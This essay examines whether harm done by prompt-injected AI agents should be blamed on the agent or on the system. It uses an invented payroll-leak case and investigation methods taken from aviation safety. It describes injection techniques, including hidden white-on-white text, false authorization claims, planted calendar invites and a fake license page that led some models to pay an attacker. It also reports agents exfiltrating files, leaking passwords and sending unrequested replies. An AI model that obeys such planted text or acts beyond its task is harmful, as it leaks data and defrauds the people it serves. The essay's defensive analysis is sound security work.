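# Incidents with manipulated AI agents: agent error or system failure?

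## Manipulated agents and what an investigation is for

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, opening web pages, sending email and running commands. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A manipulated agent is one that has acted on injected text.

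When such an agent does harm, investigators can take what safety science calls the person approach and attribute the incident to the mistake of whoever acted last, in this case the agent. Or they can take the system approach and attribute it to the conditions and missing defenses that let a foreseeable mistake cause harm. To choose between them, they need to know something about how an agent works and where outsiders can influence it.

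### From a request to an action

On its own, a model only produces text, so it needs tools to change anything in the world. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can execute, such as a mail search or a payment. The model requests one by writing text in an agreed format that names the function and its inputs. The software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces either another request or a final answer. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

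Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant of this kind, with access to their mail and files.

1. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's inbox. The software joins the request to the employer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and passes everything to the model.
2. The model produces a request to fetch the unread messages. The software fetches them and adds their contents to the model's input.
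3. One message comes from a stranger. Below a few lines of ordinary business talk it contains a passage, in white letters on a white background, that directs any AI assistant to find the payroll file and mail it to an outside address.
4. The model, whose input now includes that passage, produces a request to search for the payroll file and then a request to send it.
5. The software executes both, using the employee's own permissions.
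6. The model produces the summary. The employee reads it and sees no sign that a file has left the company.

The stranger did not need a password or a flaw in the mail server. The search tool found a file and the mail tool sent one, both working as designed.

This case is invented, but criminals are working on similar attacks. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools sold in closed forums that generate emails with hidden white-on-white text. One sample is a PDF that looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains a hidden instruction to mail out every spreadsheet. It is doubtful that an agent would act on this particular file, because of where the hidden text is placed in it.

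### Why the model can follow a stranger's text

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The employer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message become tokens in one sequence, and the model computes what is likely to come next. Nothing in that computation reliably distinguishes an order from text that merely contains one. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, said at a June 2026 conference that no dependable mechanism enforces different privileges for the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the content an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

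In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

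Developers try to separate instructions from data by labeling which text is data and training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as laying a distinction over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an intermediary that outsiders can manipulate into misusing its authority.

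The measures are still of some use. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages containing real injected text. When the models received a page as plain text, compliance with the injected text reached 8 percent among the smaller ones. When the input kept the page's structure, which can show that a passage sat in a hidden comment, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. So models do pick up cues about where text came from. But the cues only make compliance less likely, and an attacker who can send many messages needs only one to work. The page's structure also shows where a passage sat without identifying who wrote it.

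### Which failures count as manipulation

Injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the manipulative text, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its rules. In indirect injection, the text is inside something the agent reads while doing its job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an indirect attacker does not need access to the conversation between user and agent, only a place to put content, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. Sometimes the user does not have to do anything. Proofpoint found a tool that generates calendar invitations with planted instructions. Such an invitation can enter the victim's calendar automatically, and an assistant may process it without being asked.

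An investigator's first suspect after a direct injection is the user, whereas the user is usually among the victims of an indirect one. Only indirect injection produces a manipulated agent in the strict sense, which is one that acted on text from somebody other than its user or deployer.

Agents also do damage with no outsider involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. An agent can also break a rule to get its task done.

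The distinction between an agent's own mistake and an attacker's manipulation matters because the remedies differ. Screening incoming mail for hidden text would not have addressed the leaked passwords. But both kinds of failure can arise from the same conditions. Live passwords within an agent's reach are a hazard whether the agent reaches them by mistake or because an attacker steers it there.

### Who had a hand in the payroll leak

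Five parties and one piece of software contributed to the leak.

- The attacker wrote the hidden passage and sent the message.
- The model produced the requests to find and send the file.
- The employee, as user, asked for the summary and trusted the result. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against very broad requests, such as telling an agent to go through the inbox and do whatever seems necessary, because they give planted text more room. This employee asked for one narrow thing.
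- The employer, as deployer, connected the assistant to the payroll folder and to outgoing mail, though summarizing an inbox requires neither.
- The developer trained the model and released it, knowing that some injected text would get through.
- The tool maker built a mail function that sends any attachment to any address without a pause. OpenAI says it often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email. A screen showing the recipient and the attachment would have given the employee a chance to stop this one.

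One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and makes the Workspace mail and document software in which Gemini operates.

The deployer's share is easy to underrate because it dates from long before the incident and looked harmless at the time. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the impact of an injection grows with the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarize is low-risk. With the same model and the same stranger's email, an assistant without a send function would have produced at worst a misleading summary.

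### How often this happens outside laboratories

Two teams published counts of injected text on the open web in 2026. Both searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

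Most of these have little in common with the payroll attack. Site operators placed 80.6 percent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, while 1.8 percent were in comments and other user posts. In the full collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and roughly 1,500 to promote somebody's reputation. The most common template is a request for random numbers.

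Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place, and then had people review the results. Here too, most of the finds were pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files on a reader's machine, though Google judged these crude and unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count with that percentage, so the rise may be from a very low base.

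Both searches can miss unfamiliar wording, and neither could cover private inboxes, where the payroll attack takes place. There is less evidence for email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security company Barracuda found real phishing messages that carried a baited attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant summarizing the inbox. The hidden text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

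Some attackers on the web have moved past pranks. Forcepoint reported ten live injections in April 2026, with aims that included financial fraud and the theft of access keys. In July, the security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One campaign used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a three-dollar license key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment.

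Four in 26, or about 15 percent, is well above the maximum of 8 percent that Khodayari and colleagues measured. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites laboratory benchmarks in which more than 60 percent of attacks succeeded. These figures measure different things, since the lowest come from summarizing pages whose injected text was mostly crude, and the highest come from attacks that researchers built to succeed against agents with several tools. None of them directly gives a deployer the risk for a mail assistant that can send messages.

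Confirmed harm remains rare in the public record. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a security company's analysis from May, put the number of documented victims at a handful. One documented incident is the February 2026 compromise of the software package for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Proofpoint has yet to see hidden-text emails used regularly or at scale, and suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works so well. It also found injection generators on sale from about $150 a month, so attacks are already cheap to try. Security companies sell protection against these attacks and have an interest in finding them, but their reports are fairly restrained on this point.

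### Three purposes of an investigation

After the payroll leak, the employer will want to know what happened, how to stop it from happening again, and who should be held responsible. People tend to treat these as one question about the "cause", but each requires a different kind of finding.

Explaining what happened requires a full account of the sequence of events, including the parts nobody can change. Omitting the attacker's message or the model's response to it would make the account wrong, regardless of what it included about permissions and confirmation screens.

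Investigators trying to prevent further incidents are more selective. They look for factors that someone can change and that would otherwise cause the next incident too. The attacker matters less, since another could send the same message. The model's response matters to the extent that the developer can make it rarer. The send permission matters a great deal because the employer can quickly remove it.

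Accountability for the leak depends on who had a duty to the people on the payroll, who knew of the danger, and who had the power to act on that knowledge. The sequence of events cannot settle these questions. The attacker is plainly guilty but may never be found. The model took the decisive step, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a license. That leaves the employer, the developer, the tool maker and perhaps the employee, each of whom can blame another.

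In aviation, international standards make prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation, and any proceedings over blame or liability run separately. Companies that deploy AI agents usually have only one incident report, and engineers, managers and lawyers all have to rely on its "root cause" entry.

If that line reads "the model followed injected instructions", it is true and may be all the developer's training team needs. But it gives the employer no reason to revisit the permissions, and it doesn't identify anyone who could compensate the staff. "The assistant had unnecessary access to payroll and outgoing mail" is also true, and it shows what to repair, but it doesn't explain why this message succeeded when a thousand others had failed. The choice between agent error and system failure therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

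## The case for calling it agent error

Accident reports very often blame somebody's mistake. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on human error, notes that safety-critical industries commonly attribute between 50 and 90 percent of their accidents to human failure. A report that blames the agent for the payroll leak follows the same tradition, and there are real arguments for it.

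### The person approach and the Old View

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes the person approach as a focus on the unsafe acts of people at the "sharp end", such as nurses, surgeons and pharmacists. Its followers attribute those acts to forgetfulness, inattention, poor motivation and carelessness, so their remedies aim to make people's behavior less variable. Reason lists poster campaigns that appeal to fear, additional procedures, discipline, threats of litigation, retraining, and public blame.

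Sidney Dekker, who studies aviation accidents, calls much the same habit the Old View, or the bad apple theory. While Reason stresses assumptions about the person, Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, stresses the assumption that the engineered system is basically safe and unreliable people are the chief threat to it. *Two Views of ‘Human Error’*, a chapter of Dekker's *Field Guide*, adds that the Old View treats failures as unpleasant surprises that do not belong in the system. On this view, safety comes from protecting the system against people through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. Dekker's alternative, the New View, treats an error as a symptom of deeper trouble and looks for its connections to people's tools, tasks and surroundings.

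Several of the older remedies, though not posters or prosecution, have a counterpart for AI agents. A deployer can pick another model, write longer standing instructions or ask the developer for retraining. Automation is an odd remedy here, because in the payroll leak the automation itself went wrong.

Reason concedes that the person approach is attractive because blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and it suits managers and lawyers. Read and colleagues add that frontline staff work under written rules, which make their departures easy to see, while the decisions of managers and designers are older, poorly documented and look like reasonable trade-offs. The imbalance can be greater with an agent. A log may show every tool request to the second, while the only trace of the decision to connect the payroll folder is a ticked box on a settings page. Blaming software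 also damages nobody's reputation, so nobody inside the company has much reason to contest a report that does so.

### What the word "error" presupposes

Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, points out that people use "error" for the cause of a failure, for the failure itself, and for a departure from some standard. An investigator can check for a departure, provided the report names the standard. In Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a stumble is a departure from the upright, a slip from what the person intended, and a mistake from a suitable route to the goal. Every standard is also held by someone, and Shorrock, in *‘Human Error’ and ‘Honest Mistakes’*, reduces the concept of error to somebody doing what they were not supposed to do, "according to someone".

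Psychologists prefer to measure an error against the person's own intention. That standard is the hardest to apply to a model, since it is unclear whether a model has intentions. A finding of agent error therefore has to rest on other people's standards. This is not much of a problem in the payroll case, because the employee, the employer and the developer all wanted the file to stay where it was.

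A fair finding of error also requires that whoever departed from the standard could have met it. Dekker's example is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed after take-off from Miami when oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire, killing 110 people. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had loaded the generators without shipping caps. The work card told the mechanics to cap any generator that was not "expended", while the ones they were removing were "expired", and many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers. They clearly departed from a written standard, but they could not have met it because no caps were available in Miami.

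### The argument applied to the payroll leak

In its full form, the case against the payroll assistant has five steps.

1. The agent had a clear task.
2. It departed from that task.
3. A competent agent would not have done so.
4. Therefore the departure caused the loss.
5. Therefore the agent is what needs correcting.

The employee asked for a summary of the inbox, and no sensible reading of that request includes mailing a payroll file to a stranger. Other tasks are less clearly defined. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email requesting a travel refund, with a statement that the department head has approved it. An agent that handles refunds has to act on such a statement when it is true, so its task cannot be to ignore all claims made in emails. The agent-error argument is stronger when the task is narrower, and the payroll assistant's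 task was very narrow.

The log proves the departure, but it also invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as foreseeable and the steps toward it as plainly wrong. Dekker describes how this distorts investigations. Investigators pick fragments out of a long record and join them into a linear story. They list what people could have done to avoid the accident, as if that explained what people did, and they judge conduct against rules and warning signs whose importance only became clear afterwards. Whoever opens the assistant's log already knows which message was hostile. People also assign more blame when the outcome is worse, as Read and colleagues note. If the attacker had mistyped the outside address, the agent would have made the same two requests, but perhaps nobody would have looked at the log.

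An investigator with hindsight can still call the agent's action a departure, but should be careful about what the agent ought to have noticed. That question is the third step, and it has the best advocates. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and in the same sentence asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money, they argue, because people have instincts about risk, social norms for judging whom to trust, and workplace training in approvals and procedures. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop when something feels off and perhaps ask the boss. Models, in their account, reduce this context to similarity between texts and are designed to favor giving an answer over admitting ignorance. Schneier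 and Raghavan conclude that models therefore fall for flattery and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader".

By this standard the payroll assistant did badly, because a clerk who found a hidden passage asking for everyone's salary details would almost certainly have stopped. Most of the models that Zscaler tested on the fake license page did not pay, so models were capable of resisting it. Developers themselves also set a high standard for agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

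But competent people fail as well. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. *Anatomy of an Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a payroll fraud that involved no AI agent. The attacker used valid credentials to redirect several employees' salaries, the changes looked like ordinary business, and the company found out only when staff reported missing paychecks. Schneier and Raghavan also call the agent's overconfidence a training choice and its missing interruption reflex an engineering deficiency, so both result from decisions made by its developers.

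Dekker would replace the question about competence with the question of why the act made sense from inside the situation. His local rationality principle holds that people do what is reasonable given their limited knowledge, goals and resources at the time. An investigator should therefore lay out the events in plain terms, establish what information was present at each moment, and then work out how much of it the person could have noticed. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that the plane was turning left. Dekker replies that data can be available on a panel without busy pilots being able to observe it.

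The payroll assistant received a request for a summary and, further down, a passage addressed to AI assistants. If the mail software passed messages on as plain text, the agent never saw that the passage was in white lettering, the detail that makes the trick look absurd to an investigator. If the input did mark the passage as hidden text from an unknown sender, and the agent complied anyway, this reconstruction of what the agent saw counts against it.

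Dekker's principle applies only partly to AI agents. It rests on motive, on the idea that people do not come to work to do a bad job. A model has no such motive, and calling its output "rational" explains little. Investigators can still reconstruct the input before judging the output, and this is easier than in a cockpit because software can store the input word for word.

The agent's departure did cause the loss in one sense, since the file would have stayed put without the agent's two requests. A defender of the argument can add that the permissions had been in place for months without harm, so the agent's act made the difference that morning. But the stranger's message was also new that morning, and the loss also depended on the employer having connected the agent to the payroll folder and to a mail tool that sends without approval. Dekker concludes that investigators construct causes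 instead of finding them. On this view, the causal network spreads "like cracks in a window", and only the investigator decides where to stop. This goes a little far, because some stopping points serve a given purpose better than others. But investigators need a better reason to stop at the agent than that it acted last.

Even if the agent's act was the cause, the best remedy may be to change something other than the agent. In the Second World War, B-17 bomber crews kept crashing on landing. Read and colleagues report that the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two had identical switches next to each other. He attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. After he and his successors redesigned cockpit controls, errors of this kind almost disappeared, without anyone having to correct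 the pilots.

Correcting a model has an advantage over retraining a nurse, because once the developer improves the model, every deployer can use the new version. Correction also works much of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse.

Retraining an agent can also fail to correct it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a mail assistant read-only requests, such as summarizing pending messages, along with emails that invited a reply. The assistant was not supposed to send any replies. An ordinary open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, sent one in about half the cases. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did so in at least 85 percent. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither version sent anything, but the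 ordinary model flagged 90 percent of the attacks to the user and SecAlign only 55 percent. These results cover one training method on one fairly old model, so they don't show that retraining fails in general, but somebody has to test a retrained agent before relying on the correction.

Safety researchers disagree about how much of the person approach to keep. Dekker calls the Old and New Views almost totally irreconcilable. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticizes the newer schools known as the New View. Reason favors the system approach but still wants organizations both to limit dangerous errors and to build systems that tolerate the rest. His position is the easiest to defend for AI agents, since restricting a mail tool does not stop a developer from improving the model.

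### Who the operator is

Traditional accident reports use the term "operator error", and it is usually clear who the operator was. When an agent acts, the "operator" could be the model, a user who approved the action, or the engineer who set the permissions, and the recommendation depends on which one is meant.

| Operator | Act that counts as the error | Standard | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
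| Model | Requesting the search and the send | The employee's request for a summary | Retrain or replace the model |
| User | Approving the send without checking it | Advice to read confirmation requests | Warn and train staff |
| Engineer | Giving an inbox summarizer access to payroll and outgoing mail | Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task needs | Remove the permissions |

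In the payroll leak, the employee approved nothing, because the mail tool sent the file without requiring confirmation. If a confirmation screen had appeared and the employee had clicked "yes", the employee could be judged by OpenAI's advice to users, reported by The Decoder, to check such requests carefully. The employee would have had a fair chance to follow that advice if the screen showed the outside address and the payroll file. But if the screen only asked whether to finish the task, the employee would not have had that chance, and blaming them would repeat the ValuJet mistake.

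The engineer had the best opportunity of the three, with months to change a setting and no attacker interfering. An investigator might still hesitate to name the engineer, who may have connected the payroll folder for a good reason, such as letting staff ask about their own pay. Naming the engineer leads to a more useful repair than naming the model, but it is still the person approach, applied one level higher. Dekker warns that investigators who look further up an organization often stop when they find the next responsible person. Investigators would also have to ask why the engineer's choice seemed sensible, and whether the product had those permissions on by default.

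Public incident records can leave open whether an incident was agent error or system failure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the two campaigns Zscaler documented. The machine-written entry, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), puts the AI systems' "malfunction or misuse" at the center of the incident. That phrase covers the model, which may malfunction, and the attacker, who misuses it, but not the person who gave an agent the means to pay.

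### Harder cases

Whether the payroll assistant made an error also depends on what the stranger wrote. Suppose the passage was a blunt order to ignore all earlier instructions. OpenAI says that models have become less vulnerable to this kind of text as they have become smarter. If most current models would have resisted it and this one complied, then there was a standard, the assistant departed from it, and it could have done better. In that case "agent error" is a fair finding and switching to a different model is a sensible remedy, though an investigator would still want to know who chose the weak model.

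The message might instead look exactly like a genuine request from the head of payroll, so that no expert could tell the difference from the text. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two injection detectors on a mix of harmless emails and emails that claimed a false authorization. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. An automated attacker that kept adjusting the false context succeeded 96.7 percent of the time against an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks.

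They argue informally that no fixed policy can solve this. An attacker can always supply a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, like the NCSC, does not expect a complete fix.

If the agent could not have recognized the message as manipulation, failing to recognize it was not an error. A careful clerk could not have recognized it either, but could have phoned the head of payroll before sending anything. The agent might still have met the standard of verifying before it takes an irreversible step, but only if the deployer gave it a way to verify.

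Finally, suppose the employer's standing instructions had told the agent never to act on instructions in emails. Breaking a written rule looks like the clearest error, although the rule has no guaranteed priority over the stranger's text. The agent is better placed than the ValuJet mechanics, who had no caps at all, because such a rule may work most of the time, but it can't be relied on every time. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests with the same user request.

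When a person slips at a task they usually manage, people call it an error because more care would have helped. It is doubtful that a model has any equivalent of taking more care on a particular run. An investigator can still record the breach as the agent's error in the limited sense that the agent broke a rule. But a deployer who knew that the rule sometimes fails cannot treat the failure as an unpleasant surprise, which is what failures are on the Old View.

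## The case for calling it system failure

In the system approach, by contrast, Reason assumes that people will err even in the best organizations, and he traces their errors to conditions further "upstream". Safety scientists have built several models for finding those conditions. The investigator's choice of model matters because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out, a model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results.

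### The Swiss cheese model

In Reason's model, a hazardous system has several layers of defense. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as pilots and surgeons, and some are procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

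*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall contributed the idea of defense in depth from reactor design, where one safeguard stands behind another. The Australian air safety investigator Rob Lee later suggested the comparison to cheese.

Holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by somebody in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually brief. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures built in earlier, and it can lie dormant for years. Reason first called these weaknesses latent errors, but Wreathall persuaded him to change the term because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, an employer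 who connected the payroll folder so that staff could ask about their own pay may have made a sensible decision that still left a hole.

Some latent conditions are lasting gaps in the defenses, like a mail tool that sends any attachment without confirmation. Others, like Reason's examples of time pressure, understaffing and fatigue, make the mistake itself more likely. Mail software that strips out formatting might do the same for an agent, since the models Khodayari and colleagues tested complied more often when they received web pages as plain text.

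Reason argues that active failures are hard to predict in detail, but that people can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong. The company could not have known exactly which message would get past the model, but anyone who opened the settings page could have seen that a tool for summarizing mail was able to send out the payroll file.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, explains that each hole in the Swiss cheese model, meaning each failed barrier, is necessary for the accident but not sufficient to cause it. The accident would not have happened if that barrier had held. The model can therefore include both the agent's mistake and the employer's permissions in one explanation, without requiring anyone to choose the "real" cause.

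### HFACS and its four levels

Critics complained that the Swiss cheese model doesn't help investigators decide what counts as a slice or a hole in a particular accident. Two of them, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US military aviation, which sorts causes into four levels.

| Level | Example from aviation | Possible finding in the payroll leak |
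|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot misjudges a landing or breaks a rule | The agent requests the search and the send |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, or poor communication in the crew | A stranger's text reaches the model in the same input as the employee's request |
| Unsafe supervision | A commander pairs two inexperienced pilots | Nobody reviews what the assistant does with its tools |
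| Organizational influences | Budget cuts, or a weak safety policy | The employer has no policy on what an assistant may access |

The levels help an investigator look beyond the agent, but they don't fit the payroll leak perfectly. Fatigue and illness, which matter a great deal in aviation, have no counterpart in a model. The levels also cover only the organization that operates the equipment, not the developer or the tool maker, so an investigator could fill in every row and never mention the company that shipped a mail function without a confirmation screen.

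### STAMP: safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks models of this kind are still too close to a chain of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators who use her model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), explain an accident by finding out why the people, organizations and software responsible for keeping a process within safe limits did not do so. Control can fail in this way even when every component works as its makers intended.

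A thermostat has all the parts that STAMP requires. It is a controller, its control action is switching on the heating, and its feedback is the temperature reading. Its process model, meaning its internal picture of what it controls, is a single number for how warm the room is. If somebody mounts the sensor above a radiator, that number will be too high, and the thermostat will leave the heating off while the rest of the house gets cold. No part is broken, and the controller has acted correctly given its process model, but the model is wrong.

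Larger systems have controllers above controllers. Regulators constrain companies, companies constrain managers, and managers constrain the people who run the machines. Commands pass down this control structure and feedback passes up.

Leveson gives an example of what bad feedback can do. An Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure, and a backup valve in case the first one stuck. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The designers had wired the lights to show that power had reached the valve, not that it had moved. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. An earlier risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail at once, but had not considered the wiring.

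Engineers can use STAMP before an accident, through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), or after one, through Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). In STPA, analysts go through each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Then they look for situations in which a controller would do any of these things.

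### CAST, step by step

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in 2006 after trying to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. A CAST investigation has seven steps.

1. Set out the immediate events. The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22, and it was too short for their aircraft.
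2. Name the hazard and the safety constraint. The hazard was aircraft operating on wrong runways, and the constraint was that the control structure had to prevent this.
3. Draw the control structure. It included the crew, the air traffic controller, the airline, the airport authority, the company that made the charts, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
4. Examine the physical process. The aircraft had no failures.
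5. Examine each controller, starting nearest the process. For each one, record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its picture of the situation, and the context in which it acted.
6. Look at coordination between controllers, and at how the system moved toward danger over time.
7. Make recommendations.

The fifth step provides most of the explanation. The crew believed they were on runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from where they were, and their chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route. They had also heard that lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not seem strange. The analysis also includes the crew's mistakes. They held a 40-second conversation when the rules forbade it, and they did not check that their compass matched the runway's heading.

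Others responsible for the flight's safety could have corrected the crew's understanding of the situation. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the local changes, but the airline did not include it in the flight papers. The air traffic controller cleared the aircraft for takeoff while it was waiting at the wrong runway. He was working tower and radar alone and was short of sleep, and from the tower the ends of the two runways seemed to overlap. The FAA had advised that two people should do these jobs, but only verbally, and nobody confirmed that the tower was following this guidance.

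### The payroll assistant as a controller

The lowest level of the payroll control structure is the process that has to be kept safe, which is the movement of the company's files in and out of its mail system. The agent controls this process directly. Its control actions are requests to search, fetch and send, and its feedback is whatever the tools return, including the text of strangers' messages.

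An AI agent differs from an ordinary controller because it receives feedback and commands in the same form. A faulty sensor can give a thermostat the wrong temperature but can't give it a different task, whereas a message in an agent's inbox can, in effect, do both.

The employee is above the agent. Their control action is the request for a summary, and their only feedback is the summary. The employer's administrators choose the permissions and write the standing instructions. They may have a log, but it gives them feedback only if somebody reads it. The tool maker decides whether the mail function waits for approval. The developer trains the model and hears about failures through tests and customer reports, long after any particular email was sent.

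An agent's process model has to cover who is instructing it as well as the state of the inbox. After reading the stranger's message, the payroll assistant acted as if the hidden passage came from someone entitled to instruct it. It is doubtful whether a language model holds anything like a belief about this, but for the investigation it is enough that the requests on record fit a false picture of who was instructing the assistant and not the true one.

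Nobody overseeing the agent could correct that picture in time. The summary showed the employee only that the agent had finished the task, much as the lights on the relief valve showed only that power had arrived. The administrators would learn of the leak when somebody complained. Even an administrator watching the log live could not have stopped the message, because the mail tool gave them no way to hold it. At Lexington, a controller in the tower at least had a view of the airfield and a radio, but nobody could both watch the payroll assistant and step in before the message went out.

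### The argument

The case for calling the leak a system failure rests on four claims. An agent that reads strangers' mail will predictably obey instructions in some of it. Nobody can prevent every such mistake. A mistake causes harm only when other conditions are present. Those conditions are easier to change than the agent's tendency to make mistakes.

Foreseeability is the easiest of these to defend. Reason observes that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people. The pattern is stronger with agents, because thousands of deployers may be running the same model with the same weakness. The employer could not have predicted this particular message, but developers and government agencies had already published warnings about similar ones.

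The claim about further conditions holds for file theft, which requires access to the file and a way to send it. It is weaker when the agent's output itself causes the harm. If hidden text leads an assistant to summarize a phishing email as urgent and genuine, the attack can succeed without any other tool if the reader trusts the summary.

Good historical evidence supports the claim that conditions are easier to change. Leveson reports that between 1888 and 1894, 16,000 American railroad workers died while coupling cars and another 170,000 were crippled. Managers blamed careless workers and said they could do nothing except tell them to take more care. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 percent. Changing the equipment was easier than making every worker careful every time, but it was still hard. It took an act of Congress, about twenty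 years after engineers had shown that automatic coupling worked, and *Scientific American* put the cost to the railroads at $50 million.

Removing a permission is much less disruptive for the employer, but if staff had been using the assistant to ask about their pay, they would lose that ability. The comparison with railroad workers is also imperfect because a developer can retrain a model, while nobody can change human nature.

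Leveson also recounts that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Some engineers argued that safety had to be part of the design, but the Air Force did not take them seriously until its new ballistic missiles, which had no pilots to blame, began to explode. Leveson suggested that autonomous aircraft and other automation might force the same change of attitude elsewhere. AI agents could delay that change because they replace the human operator but behave enough like one to be blamed.

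### The confused deputy

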